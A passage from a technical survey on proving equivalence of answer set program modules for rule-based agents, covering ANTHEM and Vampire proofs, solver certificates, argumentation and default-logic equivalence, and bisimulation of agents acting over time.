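The three prime-number programs are tight and have no private recursion, but Vampire does not find all the proofs alone. For the version that the grounder rejects and the version whose factors run from 2 to *b*, Fandinno and colleagues cut the running time from a few minutes to a few seconds by having Vampire prove two lemmas first. One lemma states that I < I·J whenever both factors exceed 1. Such factors of a number up to *b* are therefore smaller than *b*, so limiting the factors to *b* loses nothing.

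The optimised version also limits one factor to M, the integer square root of *b*. A person would use a little algebra to show that if both factors were larger than M, their product would be at least (M+1)², which is more than *b*. The proof must also show that M exists, because without it the program would derive no composite numbers. Proving that every non-negative integer has an integer square root takes induction.

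A user can supply these ideas in a proof outline, which may contain definitions, lemmas and inductive lemmas. The outline for the primes defines sqrt(I, N) to mean that I ≥ 0 and I² ≤ N < (I+1)². An inductive lemma then states that such an I exists for every N ≥ 0. ANTHEM turns it into two separate problems for Vampire:

1. Some I satisfies sqrt(I, 0). Here I = 0 works.
2. If some I satisfies sqrt(I, N), then some J satisfies sqrt(J, N+1). If N+1 is still less than (I+1)², then J = I works. Otherwise N+1 equals (I+1)², and J = I+1 works.

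Once Vampire has proved both, ANTHEM uses the lemma as a premise in later steps. With this lemma and three others, Vampire proves the optimised program equivalent to the one whose factors run from 2 to *b*. A false lemma in an outline wastes time but does no other harm, because ANTHEM never uses an unproved lemma.

*Anthem 2.0* applies the same method to two solutions of the frame problem, the problem of describing what stays the same when an action changes something else. The programs are locally tight, so the user skips the tightness test. The proof outline is a single inductive lemma, which states that at every time from 0 on, whatever is in a place is a person. With this lemma, Vampire proves the programs equivalent for every time horizon, whereas testing could compare them only one horizon at a time.

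### The benchmark

*Anthem 2.0* compares the tool with its prototypes on 13 tasks from the tool's own examples, run on a laptop processor with 32 GB of memory. Vampire had five minutes per problem and 2, 4 or 8 cores. The table shows eight of the tasks, with times in seconds.

| Task | Equivalence | Outline | Prototype, 8 cores | 2 cores | 4 cores | 8 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes, first and second program | external | no | 2.94 | 2.56 | 1.14 | 0.54 |
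| Primes, second program and specification | external | no | timeout | 6.44 | 3.14 | 1.77 |
| Primes, second and third program | external | no | timeout | timeout | timeout | timeout |
| | | yes | – | 95.57 | 48.14 | 29.47 |
| Frame | external | no | timeout | timeout | timeout | timeout |
| | | yes | – | 36.69 | 17.97 | 7.88 |
| Division | external | no | timeout | timeout | timeout | timeout |
| | | yes | – | 6.20 | 3.21 | 1.68 |
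| Choice | strong | no | timeout | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Squares | strong | no | 69.45 | 5.71 | 2.53 | 1.20 |
| Successor | strong | no | 0.25 | 1.26 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The other five tasks took at most two seconds each. ANTHEM 2.0 solved 10 of the 13 tasks unaided and the other three with an outline, while the prototypes solved eight.

This is good evidence that the new version is stronger than the old ones, at least on these examples, but we can infer little from it about how often the tool would succeed on a working agent's rules. The developers chose the tasks from their own repository, and the programs are only a few lines long. Every pair turned out to be equivalent, so the table does not show how the tool performs when a maintainer has made a mistake. The table also leaves out the time a person needs to write an outline, which may well exceed Vampire's 30 seconds. Search times can also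 be erratic. On Squares, the prototype took 17 seconds with two cores and 141 seconds with four.

### When the search fails

If Vampire finds a proof, the programs are equivalent, provided the tools are correct. If it finds none within the time limit, the result is inconclusive. The programs may differ, a proof may require more time or another lemma, or the user guide may lack an assumption, as with the two definitions of an orphan.

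More time doesn't always help. ANTHEM gives Vampire axioms about the integers, and by Gödel's incompleteness theorem no list of axioms that a computer can generate yields every truth about addition and multiplication and nothing false. Some equivalent programs may therefore have no proof from the axioms at all. Even simple arithmetic can be difficult in practice. Hansen reports that ANTHEM struggles with this pair, assuming that n is a positive integer:

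```
p(X·X) ← X = 0..n
p(X·X) ← X = −n..n
```

A person sees at once that negative numbers add no new squares.

ANTHEM doesn't search for counterexamples, so a maintainer has to look for them separately. For external equivalence, the maintainer can run both programs on small inputs and compare the outputs. Running the orphan programs on the record of Joseph's family, for example, shows that they differ. For strong equivalence, the maintainer can replace the variables with a few constants and compare the programs using a tool such as SELP. If it finds a pair that is an SE-model of only one program, Turner's construction gives a context to try. The maintainer still has to run the original programs in that context, because limiting the constants can make equivalent programs look different. With X limited to 1 and 2, for instance, the first successor rule yields `q(3) ← p(2)` and the second yields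 `q(1) ← p(0)`, so the two seem to disagree.

ANTHEM can check each direction of an external equivalence separately, so a partly successful search can narrow down the problem. Suppose Vampire proves that every output set of the new module is also an output set of the old one, but can't prove the reverse. The new module is then a refinement, meaning that it allows no behaviour the original didn't. That may be enough for a maintainer who wants to remove options, though a module with no answer sets also passes this test.

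For rules without variables, provers for here-and-there logic can prove or disprove equivalence. *Implementing the First-Order Logic of Here and There* (Otten and Schaub, 2026) presents four such provers. One uses proof rules made for this logic, and the others add axioms to a formula and pass it to provers for intuitionistic logic. When the first prover works on a propositional formula, each step replaces some formula with smaller ones, so the search always ends, and a failed search means that the original formula is not valid. With variables, the search may run forever, as in classical logic. The logic has no built-in arithmetic, so these provers cannot yet replace ANTHEM on programs like the primes program.

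### Counting and conditional literals

Agents often need to count. A module might record how many people other than the mailbox's owner will receive a message, and a maintainer might replace the first of these rules with the second:

```
others(Y) ← count{X : recipient(X), X ≠ owner} = Y
others(Y−1) ← count{X : recipient(X)} = Y
```

If both modules also contain the fact `recipient(owner)`, they are strongly equivalent. *Deductive Systems for Logic Programs with Counting* uses this pair with other names. An earlier proof system could not handle the pair because it defined "at least *n* values" separately for each number *n*, and in these modules the number is the variable Y.

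The new system defines counting step by step. Start(X, N) means that there is an increasing sequence of N recipients beginning with X:

- Start(X, 1) holds if X is a recipient.
- Start(X, N+1) holds if X is a recipient and Start(U, N) holds for some U that comes after X.

For any positive N, there are at least N recipients if Start(X, N) holds for some X. Since N is now a variable, induction on N can prove that removing the owner lowers the count by exactly one.

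Any equivalence proved in this system is correct, but it is an open question whether the system can prove every strong equivalence between programs with counting. A second system can prove all of them, but it has rules with infinitely many premises, so a computer cannot write out its proofs. The split into "here" and "there" copies also works for the first system, so Vampire could search for proofs in that system, but ANTHEM does not yet support this.

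*SM-based Semantics for Answer Set Programs Containing Conditional Literals and Arithmetic* (2025) lays the groundwork for another extension, to conditional literals, which put a condition on part of a rule body. In a graph-colouring program, for example, they allow a single constraint to require every node to have a colour, without an auxiliary predicate for "this node has a colour". An equivalence proof then has one fewer hidden predicate to define and relate to the other program. The paper proves that its translation of such rules matches the behaviour of CLINGO, but automated verification is still only planned.

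### What the proof relies on

When ANTHEM reports success, the user relies on several things that nobody has checked for the case at hand.

One thing that has to be trusted is the translation of rules into formulas. Researchers proved it correct on paper, but for a mathematical definition of the rule language rather than for CLINGO's code, and the two can differ. For example, *Anthem 2.0* prints a formula for division that requires the remainder to be at least 0 and less than the divisor, so 6 / −2 has no value. The paper lists making division consistent with CLINGO among its planned improvements. Until then, a proof about rules that use division may not hold for the solver that runs the agent. ANTHEM's own code can also differ from the theory. Hansen reports that the earlier prototype's code did, and that the rewrite corrected some of the prototype's axioms and the way it represented types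 of variables.

A single false axiom could make every equivalence provable, and so could contradictory assumptions in a user guide. If the user skipped the tightness test, the result also depends on a proof by hand that the programs are locally tight.

Published proof rules can contain errors too. Otten and Schaub implemented a calculus that Mints had published and had to correct one of its rules. As printed, the rule allowed a proof of a formula that is not valid in here-and-there logic.

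Vampire itself has around 200 inference rules. *The Vampire Diary* (Bártek, Bhayat and colleagues, 2025) describes how the prover has gained arithmetic, induction and higher-order logic over a decade of development. These features make it more useful for verifying software, but they also add code that could contain mistakes. One remedy is to have a smaller, simpler program check each step of the proof, which Vampire can print.

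*Case Study* (2025) describes a mode in which Vampire outputs its proofs as scripts for Dedukti, an independent proof checker. The user has to trust Dedukti and confirm that the script states the original problem and adds no axioms. Some steps have no translation yet, so Dedukti prints a warning for them and the user has to take them on trust. *Hammering Higher Order Set Theory* (2025) reports such gaps in the steps that convert formulas into the form Vampire works with.

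Bodingbauer, Hajdu and colleagues (2026), in *Lean on Vampire Proofs (Short Paper)*, use the proof assistant Lean instead. Their version of Vampire writes each inference as a small theorem, which Lean proves again, and then combines the theorems into a proof of the original statement. On a standard collection of problems, Lean confirmed 98 per cent of proofs (3,785 of 3,860) for problems already in Vampire's internal form and 85 per cent (3,296 of 3,897) for problems stated as ordinary formulas. Most of the remaining proofs reached Lean's five-minute limit.

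The method of Bodingbauer and colleagues does not yet cover ANTHEM's proofs. It handles logic with a single type of variable and leaves several types for future work, whereas ANTHEM distinguishes integers and symbols from general values. For now, ANTHEM's success message is not a certificate, because someone who doubts it can do little more than rerun the same prover.

### Certificates from answer set solvers

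Even a correct equivalence proof shows only that two modules should behave the same. The agent's actual behaviour also depends on the solver that computes its answer sets. Tools such as DLPEQ need a reliable solver for the proof as well, because they conclude that two programs are equivalent when the solver finds no solution.

For rules without disjunction, anyone can quickly check an answer set that a solver returns. A solver's report that no answer set exists comes with nothing to check. In *Inconsistency Proofs for ASP*, Alviano, Dodaro and colleagues (2019) proposed a format for recording a solver's reasoning, so that another program can confirm the result in time polynomial in the length of the record. They added it to the solver WASP for programs without disjunction.

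Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, extends the idea to CLINGO in its default configuration. The email module M1 with the rule `flagged ← send` has no answer set, and a short certificate in this style shows how the format works. The checker first computes the completion from the rules, without relying on the solver. Two of the conditions it obtains are

- flagged ∨ send, from `send ← not flagged`
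- ¬send ∨ flagged, from `flagged ← send`

Both conditions hold if `send` and `flagged` are true, so the completion alone does not rule out that candidate. The certificate then identifies the set {send, flagged}, whose atoms could support each other in a circle. The only rule that could support either atom from outside the circle is `send ← not flagged`. The checker may therefore add the condition that `flagged` is true only if `flagged` is false, which simplifies to ¬flagged. By the first condition, `send` must then be true, and by the second, so must `flagged`. This contradicts ¬flagged, so there is no answer set. The certificate specifies which conditions to use at each step, so the checker does not have to search.

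Philipp ran CLINGO 16,015 times on about 3,400 programs with 100 combinations of options. In 322 runs, CLINGO did not produce a proof because the format did not support the options. Two separately written checkers both accepted 15,662 of the remaining 15,693 proofs, of which 5,874 concerned programs without answer sets. Writing the proofs slowed solving by about 16 per cent. The same families of programs had served as acceptance tests during development, so the success rate may be lower on other programs.

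The project also showed that such checks are needed. Philipp found that CLASP, the solver inside CLINGO, could report that a program had no answer sets when it had two. The error affected one kind of choice rule. CLINGO's grounder avoids it by adding an auxiliary atom, so it arose only in variable-free programs written directly in the solver's input format by people or other tools. An equivalence checker that generates such input could have declared two different programs equivalent. The developers fixed the error within days of his report.

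AI agents wrote all the code and proofs for Philipp's checkers, and a person reviewed only the specifications, which state what an accepted certificate means. The proof assistant Isabelle confirmed that one checker meets its specification, and the program verifier Verus did so for the other. Tests of the specification against CLINGO, on 615 programs of at most four atoms and 343 programs with weighted conditions or optimisation, found no disagreement. Isabelle, Verus, the compilers and the code that reads the input files must still be trusted.

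The certificates also don't cover grounding. They start from the variable-free program, so if the grounder drops or mistranslates a rule, the solver can produce a valid certificate for the wrong program. ANTHEM's proofs don't involve grounding, but an agent that runs on CLINGO still depends on it.

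## Do the same tests work for defaults, arguments, priorities and numeric constraints?

So far, we have only considered updates that add rules or facts to an answer set program. Many other agents weigh arguments against each other, let a new rule outrank an old one, or combine rules with arithmetic. Strong equivalence is easy to define for all of them as agreement after every possible update, but the right test depends on what an update can do.

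### Arguments and attacks

Abstract argumentation, which Dung introduced in 1995, represents only which arguments attack which, not their content. An argumentation framework is a finite set of arguments with a set of attacks, each from one argument to another or to itself. A set of arguments is a stable extension if no member attacks itself or another member, and every argument outside the set is attacked by a member.

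*On Strong Equivalence Notions in Logic Programming and Abstract Argumentation* (Buraglio, Dvořák and Woltran, 2026) uses a known translation between argumentation frameworks and logic programs. Each argument becomes the head of one rule, and the rule's body lists the argument's attackers, each negated with `not`. The framework's stable extensions are exactly the program's answer sets.

Updating a framework means joining it to another by pooling their arguments and attacks. Two frameworks are strongly equivalent if they have the same stable extensions whenever the same third framework is joined to each. Oikarinen and Woltran proved in 2011 that this holds exactly when the two have the same kernel. For stable extensions, the kernel is the framework without the attacks that self-attacking arguments make on other arguments. Other definitions of an acceptable set of arguments have their own kernels.

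Suppose an email agent weighs three arguments, `send`, `hold` and `doubt`. The argument `doubt` is the objection that no automatic argument about this mailbox can be trusted. It is itself automatic, so it attacks itself. It also attacks `send`, and `send` attacks both `doubt` and `hold`. Buraglio and colleagues use a framework with this structure. The table compares it with two variants, before and after adding an argument, `verified`, that attacks `doubt`.

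| Framework | Stable extensions alone | After the update | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | {send} | {verified, send} | `doubt` → `doubt`, `send` → `doubt`, `send` → `hold` |
| without the attack of `doubt` on `send` | {send} | {verified, send} | the same |
| with an added attack of `hold` on `send` | {send} | {verified, send}, {verified, hold} | has `hold` → `send` as well |

All three frameworks are equivalent in the ordinary sense, but only the first two are strongly equivalent. The attack of `doubt` on `send` never matters, because only attacks by members of a set count towards making it stable, and `doubt` attacks itself, so it can't belong to a stable extension. This remains true when frameworks are joined, since joining never removes an attack.

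Every other attack matters in some context. Suppose b attacks c in one framework but not in the other, and b does not attack itself. If we add a new argument that attacks every existing argument except b and c, the set containing b and the new argument is stable only in the framework where b attacks c. `verified` is such an argument for the attack of `hold` on `send`.

Comparing kernels takes little more than one pass over the attacks, whereas testing strong equivalence of logic programs is coNP-complete. But very few simplifications pass the kernel test. If no argument attacks itself, two frameworks are strongly equivalent only if they are identical.

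### A discredited witness

Since frameworks translate into programs with the same solutions, one might expect the two tests to agree. A detective story from Buraglio and colleagues shows why they don't. One person committed a murder, and there are two suspects, X and Y. Witnesses report that both were far from the scene. As a program, the detective's knowledge is:

```
guilty_x ← not guilty_y, not alibi
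guilty_y ← not guilty_x, not alibi
alibi
```

In the framework, `guilty_x` and `guilty_y` attack each other, and `alibi` attacks both. Both versions have the single solution {alibi}, so the case stays open.

Then the detective learns that Z, on whose word the alibi rests, was drunk that night. In the framework, this adds an argument `drunk` that attacks `alibi`. The corresponding program is:

```
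alibi ← not drunk
drunk
```

On their own, this program and the new piece of framework also agree, since both have the solution {drunk}. But they differ once each is combined with the earlier knowledge. The framework then has the stable extensions {drunk, guilty_x} and {drunk, guilty_y}, so either suspect may be the murderer. The program has the answer set {alibi, drunk}. It keeps the alibi because it still contains the fact `alibi`, and the new rule only adds a second way to derive it.

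*On the Existence of Characterization Logics and Fundamental Properties of Argumentation Semantics* (Baumann, 2020) explains the mismatch between argumentation frameworks and logic programs with two attacks on one argument. If b attacks a, the program is `a ← not b`, and if c attacks a, it is `a ← not c`. A framework with both attacks translates into `a ← not b, not c`, which derives `a` only if both attackers are absent. The union of the two separate programs derives `a` if either attacker is absent, because adding a rule for an atom makes it easier to derive, whereas adding an attack on an argument makes it harder to accept.

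This affects which replacements are safe. Suppose a maintainer deletes `not guilty_y` from the first rule, reasoning that the rule can't apply anyway while the alibi stands. In the program, this is safe in every context, because no added rule can remove the fact `alibi`. In the framework, however, the change deletes `guilty_y`'s attack on `guilty_x`. Once `drunk` defeats the alibi, the shortened framework has only the extension {drunk, guilty_x}, so an agent using it would convict X even though the evidence against both suspects is the same. Buraglio and colleagues use the same change, with other atom names, to show that strongly equivalent programs can have frameworks that are not strongly equivalent.

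A logic programmer can allow for a discredited witness by writing `alibi ← not drunk` from the start. Adding the fact `drunk` would then remove the alibi, and the test for strong equivalence would reject the maintainer's change. But the programmer has to foresee the exception, whereas in an argumentation framework anyone can add an attack on any argument later.

### Updating a rule instead of adding one

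Buraglio and colleagues resolve the mismatch by redefining a program update as an operation they call rule refinement. They first define it for programs in which each atom is the head of at most one rule and every condition is negated with `not`. If the program has no rule with the same head as the incoming one, refinement adds the incoming rule. Otherwise, it adds the incoming rule's conditions to the existing rule.

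In the detective's program, refining the fact `alibi` with `alibi ← not drunk` replaces the fact with that rule. With the fact `drunk` as well, the program has the answer sets {drunk, guilty_x} and {drunk, guilty_y}, as the framework does. Buraglio and colleagues prove that refining one program with another always corresponds to joining their frameworks. Two programs of this kind are therefore interchangeable under refinement exactly when their frameworks have the same kernel.

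The kernel also has a direct reading in terms of rules. If the rule for an atom p has `not p` in its own body, one may delete `not p` from all other rules. The email framework translates into:

```
doubt ← not doubt, not send
send ← not doubt
hold ← not send
```

In the email program, a maintainer may shorten the second rule to the fact `send` if all later updates are refinements. If updates can add rules in the usual way, someone could add the fact `doubt`, and the original program would then have the answer set {doubt, hold} while the shortened one would have {doubt, send}. Neither test is stricter in every case, because the detective's program can lose a condition if updates add rules but not if they refine them, and the reverse is true of the email program.

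Buraglio and colleagues extend refinement to programs with several rules for the same atom by giving each rule an identifier. An incoming rule adds its conditions to the existing rule with the same identifier, or becomes a new rule if there is none. For two programs to remain equivalent under these updates, each rule must have the same conditions in both. It must also have the same head, unless in both programs its head appears after `not` in its body. For example, `a ← not a, not b` may replace `b ← not a, not b`, because neither rule can support its own head.

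Any two programs that pass this test are also strongly equivalent in the usual sense, so the test is safe for agents that receive both kinds of update. But it comes close to requiring identical text. A maintainer can't even delete an exact duplicate of a rule, since a later update might refine one copy and leave the other alone. These results don't cover the email module M1, because `send ← flagged` has a condition without `not`. Buraglio and colleagues leave such rules to future work and expect to need frameworks in which arguments can support each other.

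### Defaults and priorities

Default logic (Reiter, 1980) has rules called defaults. The default φ : ψ / ξ means that if φ is known and ψ is consistent with everything the agent concludes, the agent concludes ξ. Here φ, ψ and ξ can be any propositional formulas. An extension is a stable set of conclusions, much like an answer set, and it contains everything that follows from its members by classical logic.

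Writing M1, M2 and the record-keeping rule as defaults gives the same result. Once the context contains that rule, M2 still has an extension and M1 has none.

Default logic needs its own test, though, because a context can contain formulas that no program rule expresses in the same way. Suppose a maintainer merges the defaults "if `approved` is known, conclude `send`" and "if `urgent` is known, conclude `send`" into "if `approved ∨ urgent` is known, conclude `send`". The corresponding change to a logic program is safe in every context. In default logic, someone may add the formula `approved ∨ urgent` without saying which of the two holds. The merged default then applies, but neither original does, because neither `approved` nor `urgent` is known. In a disjunctive program, each answer set would contain one of the two atoms and therefore `send`.

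Turner's 2001 characterisation of strong equivalence covers default theories as well as logic programs. Baumann also points to Truszczyński's 2006 algebraic account, which is based on what the semantics of logic programs and default logic have in common. That account does not apply directly to argumentation, because joining two argumentation frameworks does not correspond to the way it combines knowledge.

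Priorities give an update still more influence over existing rules. Many rule systems let conflicting rules apply at the same time and rank them to decide which prevails, for instance when one rule permits a request and another forbids it. Take a simple system in which every rule has a label and the highest-ranked applicable rule wins. An email module contains two rules:

```
r1: send ← approved
r2: send ← approved, internal
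```

Without priorities, r2 is redundant in every context, because r1 applies whenever r2 does. But suppose the context adds a rule r3, `hold ← late`, which conflicts with `send`. The context also ranks r2 above r3 and r3 above r1. The agent then sends a late, approved internal message if r2 is present, but holds it if r2 is removed, because r3 overrides r1.

The two modules can behave differently because the context can rank r1 and r2 separately, just as a refinement can change one copy of a duplicate rule. If the context can only rank the module as a whole, r1 and r2 always have the same rank and deleting r2 is safe again. A module's declared interface should therefore include its rule labels if other people may use them, and a maintainer who wants freedom to simplify the module should keep them hidden.

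### Numeric constraints

Some answer set solvers accept conditions on numeric variables, such as "the speed is above 100", and pass them to a separate procedure for arithmetic. *Strong Equivalence in Answer Set Programming with Constraints* gives an example about a car, where `alarm` means that the alarm is set and s is the speed in km/h:

```
← not alarm, s ≥ 120
alarm ← s > 100
```

The constraint forbids speeds of 120 or more without an alarm. A maintainer wants to delete it because the other rule already sets the alarm at speeds above 100. Here-and-there logic can't justify the deletion if it treats `s ≥ 120` and `s > 100` as unrelated atoms, since a context could then make `s ≥ 120` true and `s > 100` false.

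The extended logic keeps the two worlds, "here" and "there", but describes each by the values of its variables instead of a set of true atoms. A variable may have no value. Every variable with a value "here" has the same value "there", but other variables may have values only "there". A numeric condition is true in a world if the values in that world satisfy it. An ordinary atom becomes a variable that either has the value "true" or has no value, so the original logic is a special case.

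The constraint is redundant because no pair of worlds can satisfy `alarm ← s > 100` and violate the constraint. A violation would require s to be at least 120 and `alarm` to be false in the world "there". But s would then be above 100, so the rule would make `alarm` true in that world. The rule and the constraint together are therefore strongly equivalent to the rule alone. If the constraint began at 90, it would not be redundant, because it would exclude a speed of 95 with `alarm` false, which the rule allows.

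Equivalence in the extended logic always guarantees strong equivalence. The converse requires a condition def(x) for each variable x, meaning "x has some value". Turner's construction of a separating context then works almost unchanged, with def(x) in place of the atoms. The context need not contain any numbers, because the worlds "here" and "there" can differ only in whether a variable has a value, not in what that value is.

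This result compares the programs in every context that the extended logic can express, so two strongly equivalent programs have the same answer sets whatever program is added to both. The paper does not state the converse, that two programs are strongly equivalent if they have the same answer sets whatever program is added to both. A successful check is therefore enough to justify a replacement, but a check may fail only because of a context that nobody could write in the solver's language.

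How hard it is to test strong equivalence depends on the arithmetic in the numeric conditions. If a procedure can decide in polynomial time whether a set of conditions has a solution, the test is coNP-complete, as it is without numbers. If the conditions may be polynomial equations over the integers, no algorithm decides strong equivalence in every case, even when each program is a single fact. The linear conditions in the car example fall between these cases. Strong equivalence is still decidable for them, but the coNP-completeness result does not apply directly because finding integer solutions to systems of linear conditions is NP-hard.

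### Does every formalism have such a logic?

Two programs are strongly equivalent exactly when they are equivalent in here-and-there logic. Baumann asks whether every formalism has a logic that works this way. Baumann defines a language as any set of elements, such as rules, defaults or attacks, and a theory as a set of these elements. The semantics assigns each theory a set of models, and an update takes the union of two theories.

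In classical logic, the models of the union of two theories are the models they share. Baumann calls this the intersection property and counts any logic that has it as classical. In such a logic, two theories with the same models still have the same models after the same addition to both, so ordinary and strong equivalence coincide. SE-models have this property, which is why comparing the SE-models of two programs shows whether they are equivalent in every context.

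All logics with the intersection property are monotonic, but monotonicity alone does not guarantee that equivalent theories stay equivalent when the same elements are added to both. Baumann gives an example with two elements, a and b. The empty theory and {a} are equivalent because both have the models 1 and 2. Adding b to each ends the equivalence, since {b} has the model 2 and {a, b} has no models. In this logic, adding elements never adds a model, and the consequences are monotonic.

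A characterisation logic for a formalism has the same language as the formalism and has the intersection property, and two theories are ordinarily equivalent in it exactly when they are strongly equivalent in the formalism. Baumann proves that any two characterisation logics for the same formalism have the same structure of model sets, even if they describe the models differently.

Some formalisms have no characterisation logic. Suppose theories are sets of natural numbers, finite theories have no models, and all infinite theories have the same nonempty set of models. Adding a single number never makes a finite theory infinite, so every {n} is strongly equivalent to the empty theory. A characterisation logic would therefore have to give each {n} the same models as the empty theory. By the intersection property, the set of all numbers would then have those models too, but it is not strongly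 equivalent to the empty theory.

The example relies on combining infinitely many small theories. Baumann shows that a characterisation logic exists whenever the union of all theories strongly equivalent to a given one is also strongly equivalent to it. Finite languages and abstract argumentation both meet this condition. If theories and contexts are always finite, as they are for the rule sets people write in practice, every formalism in this setting has a characterisation logic without any further condition.

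For finite theories, the construction takes the models of a theory T to be all finite theories that are strongly equivalent to some finite extension of T. The main step of the proof is short:

1. Suppose T₁ and T₂ have the same models. T₂ is a model of itself, so it is also a model of T₁.
2. T₂ is therefore strongly equivalent to some theory S that contains T₁.
3. Adding T₁ to S changes nothing, so adding T₁ to T₂ gives a theory strongly equivalent to T₂.
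4. By the same argument, adding T₂ to T₁ gives a theory strongly equivalent to T₁.
5. T₁ and T₂ are both strongly equivalent to their union, and hence to each other.

A maintainer can't use this construction as a test, because checking whether a theory is a model of M1 already requires deciding whether it is strongly equivalent to some extension of M1. Baumann says such semantics are usually far from intuitive and intends them to prove that a characterisation logic exists. For each formalism, researchers still have to find a logic with models as simple as pairs of sets, and a practical way to compare those models. For argumentation frameworks, the general approach did lead Baumann to a meaningful description of strong equivalence in terms of models, whereas earlier results had only compared attacks.

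The theorem also requires updates to be unions, and whether they are depends on how one divides a theory into elements. Baumann treats each argument and each attack in a framework as an element, so joining two frameworks is a union of sets. Rules with priorities also meet this requirement if the elements are labelled rules and statements such as "r2 outranks r3", and if updates only add elements. If maintainers can also delete elements, the guarantee no longer holds. For example, a module containing only the fact `send` is strongly equivalent to one containing both `send` and `send ← approved`. If someone deletes the fact from both modules, only the second still sends an approved message.

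## What must be preserved when the agent acts over time?

The equivalences so far compare what an agent may conclude at one moment. But an agent must also turn its conclusions into an action, and then do so again in a world that the action has changed. Two strongly equivalent modules can still lead an agent to act differently.

### From answer sets to actions

The disjunction `send ∨ hold` and the two rules `send ← not hold` and `hold ← not send` are strongly equivalent when the constraint `← send, hold` is added to each. Both versions then have the answer sets {send} and {hold}. Suppose the agent acts on the first answer set its solver finds. Which one the solver finds first can depend on the form and order of the rules, so the agent may send the message with one version and hold it with the other. The equivalence proof guarantees only that both versions have the same answer sets.

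A maintainer can add rules until only one answer set remains, so that the solver has no choice to make. Alternatively, the agent can compute all the answer sets and apply a fixed preference, such as holding a message whenever that is an option. The preference must depend only on visible atoms. For example, if the agent prefers the answer set with the fewest atoms, a refactoring that adds the hidden atom `cleared` to some answer sets can change its decision.

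Replacing a module can also change the behaviour of an agent that chooses among answer sets at random. If the agent picks {send} and {hold} with equal probability, it sends half of its messages on average. If a rewrite splits {send} into {send, log1} and {send, log2}, where `log1` and `log2` are hidden, the agent sends two thirds of them. External equivalence would accept this rewrite, but modular equivalence would not.

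A series of choices can fail even if each one is acceptable. Suppose a robot is at a junction where the left and right corridors both lead to its goal in three steps. Before every step, its planning module finds all routes of at most six steps, and the solver returns one of them. With the old module, the solver happens to return the left route each time, and the robot reaches the goal. With an equivalent new module, the solver might return the left route, then a route that turns back and goes right, then the left route again. If it keeps alternating like this, the robot never reaches the goal, even though each action starts a route that would. A planning module that accepts only shortest routes would fix this, because every step would then bring the robot closer to the goal, whichever route the solver returns.

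Speed also matters, because an agent that holds a message whenever the solver misses a one-second deadline will hold more messages if the new module is slower. Differences in speed can be large, as the solving times for the pigeonhole program showed.

The order of rules doesn't affect answer sets, but it does affect agents that work through their rules from the top. *A principled analysis of Behavior Trees and their generalisations* (Biggar, Zamani and Shames, 2020) describes one such design, the teleo-reactive program. It is a list of conditions, each with an action, and the agent performs the action of the first condition that holds. Swapping two rules changes what the agent does whenever both conditions hold and no earlier one does. For agents in which several rules can apply at once, *Model checking ontology‐driven reasoning agents using strategy and abstraction* (Rakib and Faruqui, 2020)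 includes each agent's reasoning strategy in the description given to a model checker, a tool that explores every possible run of a system to test whether a property holds.

A module may also keep state between calls, so two modules that behave the same way on the first call may behave differently on the next. *Modularity in Agent Programming Languages* (Dastani, Mol and Steunebrink, 2008) adds modules to 2APL, a language for programming agents with beliefs and goals. When an agent releases an ordinary module, 2APL deletes that copy, but a singleton module keeps its state for the next use. In the paper's example, an administrator agent gives a module the name of a new user to register. If the module is a singleton and still holds a name from an earlier call, it could register two users.

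### Traces, bisimulation and refinement

For agents with memory, the comparison has to cover sequences of actions. We can model an agent as a set of states joined by arrows, each labelled with an action. A trace is the sequence of labels along a path from the start state, and two agents are trace equivalent if they have the same traces.

Two small email agents have the same traces but commit to a choice at different moments:

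- The late agent opens a message and reaches a state where it can either send or hold it.
- The early agent has two arrows labelled `open`. One leads to a state where it can only send the message, and the other to a state where it can only hold it.

Both agents have the same traces: the empty trace, `open`, `open, send` and `open, hold`. If the mail server is down and sending is impossible, the late agent holds the message, but the early agent may have committed to sending when it opened the message, in which case it is stuck.

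Bisimulation is a stricter comparison that detects this difference. A relation between the states of two agents is a bisimulation if, whenever it relates a state s of one agent to a state t of the other,

1. for every arrow from s to some state s′, there is an arrow with the same label from t to a state t′ that the relation pairs with s′, and
2. for every arrow from t to some state t′, there is likewise a matching arrow from s.

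Two agents are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates their start states. The late and early agents are not bisimilar. The early agent can open the message and reach the state where it can only send, but the late agent's only matching arrow leads to the state with both options. A bisimulation that related the start states would also have to relate these two states, which it can't do because only one of them has an arrow labelled `hold`.

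Bisimilarity is a congruence for the usual ways of running agents side by side, so bisimilar agents can get stuck in the same situations in any context. If neither agent has a state with two outgoing transitions that share a label, trace equivalence implies bisimilarity. The difference between trace equivalence and bisimilarity matters only for agents that make internal choices, such as one whose solver picks among answer sets.

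A proof by bisimulation checks only single steps, but its result covers runs of any length. Suppose an old module counts the reminders it has sent, its replacement stores their dates, and both stop after three. One can relate each count n to every list of n dates. From related states, either both modules send a reminder or both stop, and they end in related states again. They therefore always behave alike, even though they store different data.

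A maintainer may want only a refinement, which adds no behaviour. For example, an agent that opens each message and always holds it refines the late agent. If every run of the original meets a requirement, such as "no flagged message goes out", so does every run of the refinement. An agent that does nothing would also pass a comparison of traces alone, because its only trace is the empty one. Comparing complete runs, which end only when the agent cannot continue, can exclude it.

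Complete runs still don't show when an agent commits. The early and late agents have the same complete runs, so each refines the other. When the mail server is down, though, the early agent has an additional complete run that ends after `open`. A requirement such as "after opening a message, the agent can still hold it" is about the options available in a state, so checking it requires a comparison like bisimulation.

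### Controllers without memory

Comparing two agents is easier if neither has memory. *A principled analysis of Behavior Trees and their generalisations* calls a control architecture reactive if its decisions depend only on the current state of the environment. Suppose a robot drops a block on the way to a bin. A reactive controller makes it look for the block again, whereas a badly designed controller with memory may keep it moving towards the bin. Two reactive controllers behave identically if they choose the same action in every state.

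Whether a controller is reactive depends on what counts as the current state. Biggar and colleagues show a controller that recharges a robot when its battery falls below 10 per cent. The robot can switch back and forth between charging and working at that threshold, so they also show a version with an extra variable that prevents this. In the second version, a robot with its battery at 50 per cent may be charging or working, depending on the variable. That controller is reactive only if the variable counts as part of its input, so a comparison with another controller has to include the variable too.

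Behaviour trees are a popular kind of reactive controller. They began in computer games and have spread to robotics. The leaves of the tree are conditions and actions. Each returns Success, Failure or, if an action is still under way, Running. Two kinds of inner node combine them:

- A Sequence, written →, runs its children from left to right as long as they return Success. It returns Success only if all of them do.
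- A Fallback, written ?, runs its children from left to right as long as they return Failure. It returns Failure only if all of them do.

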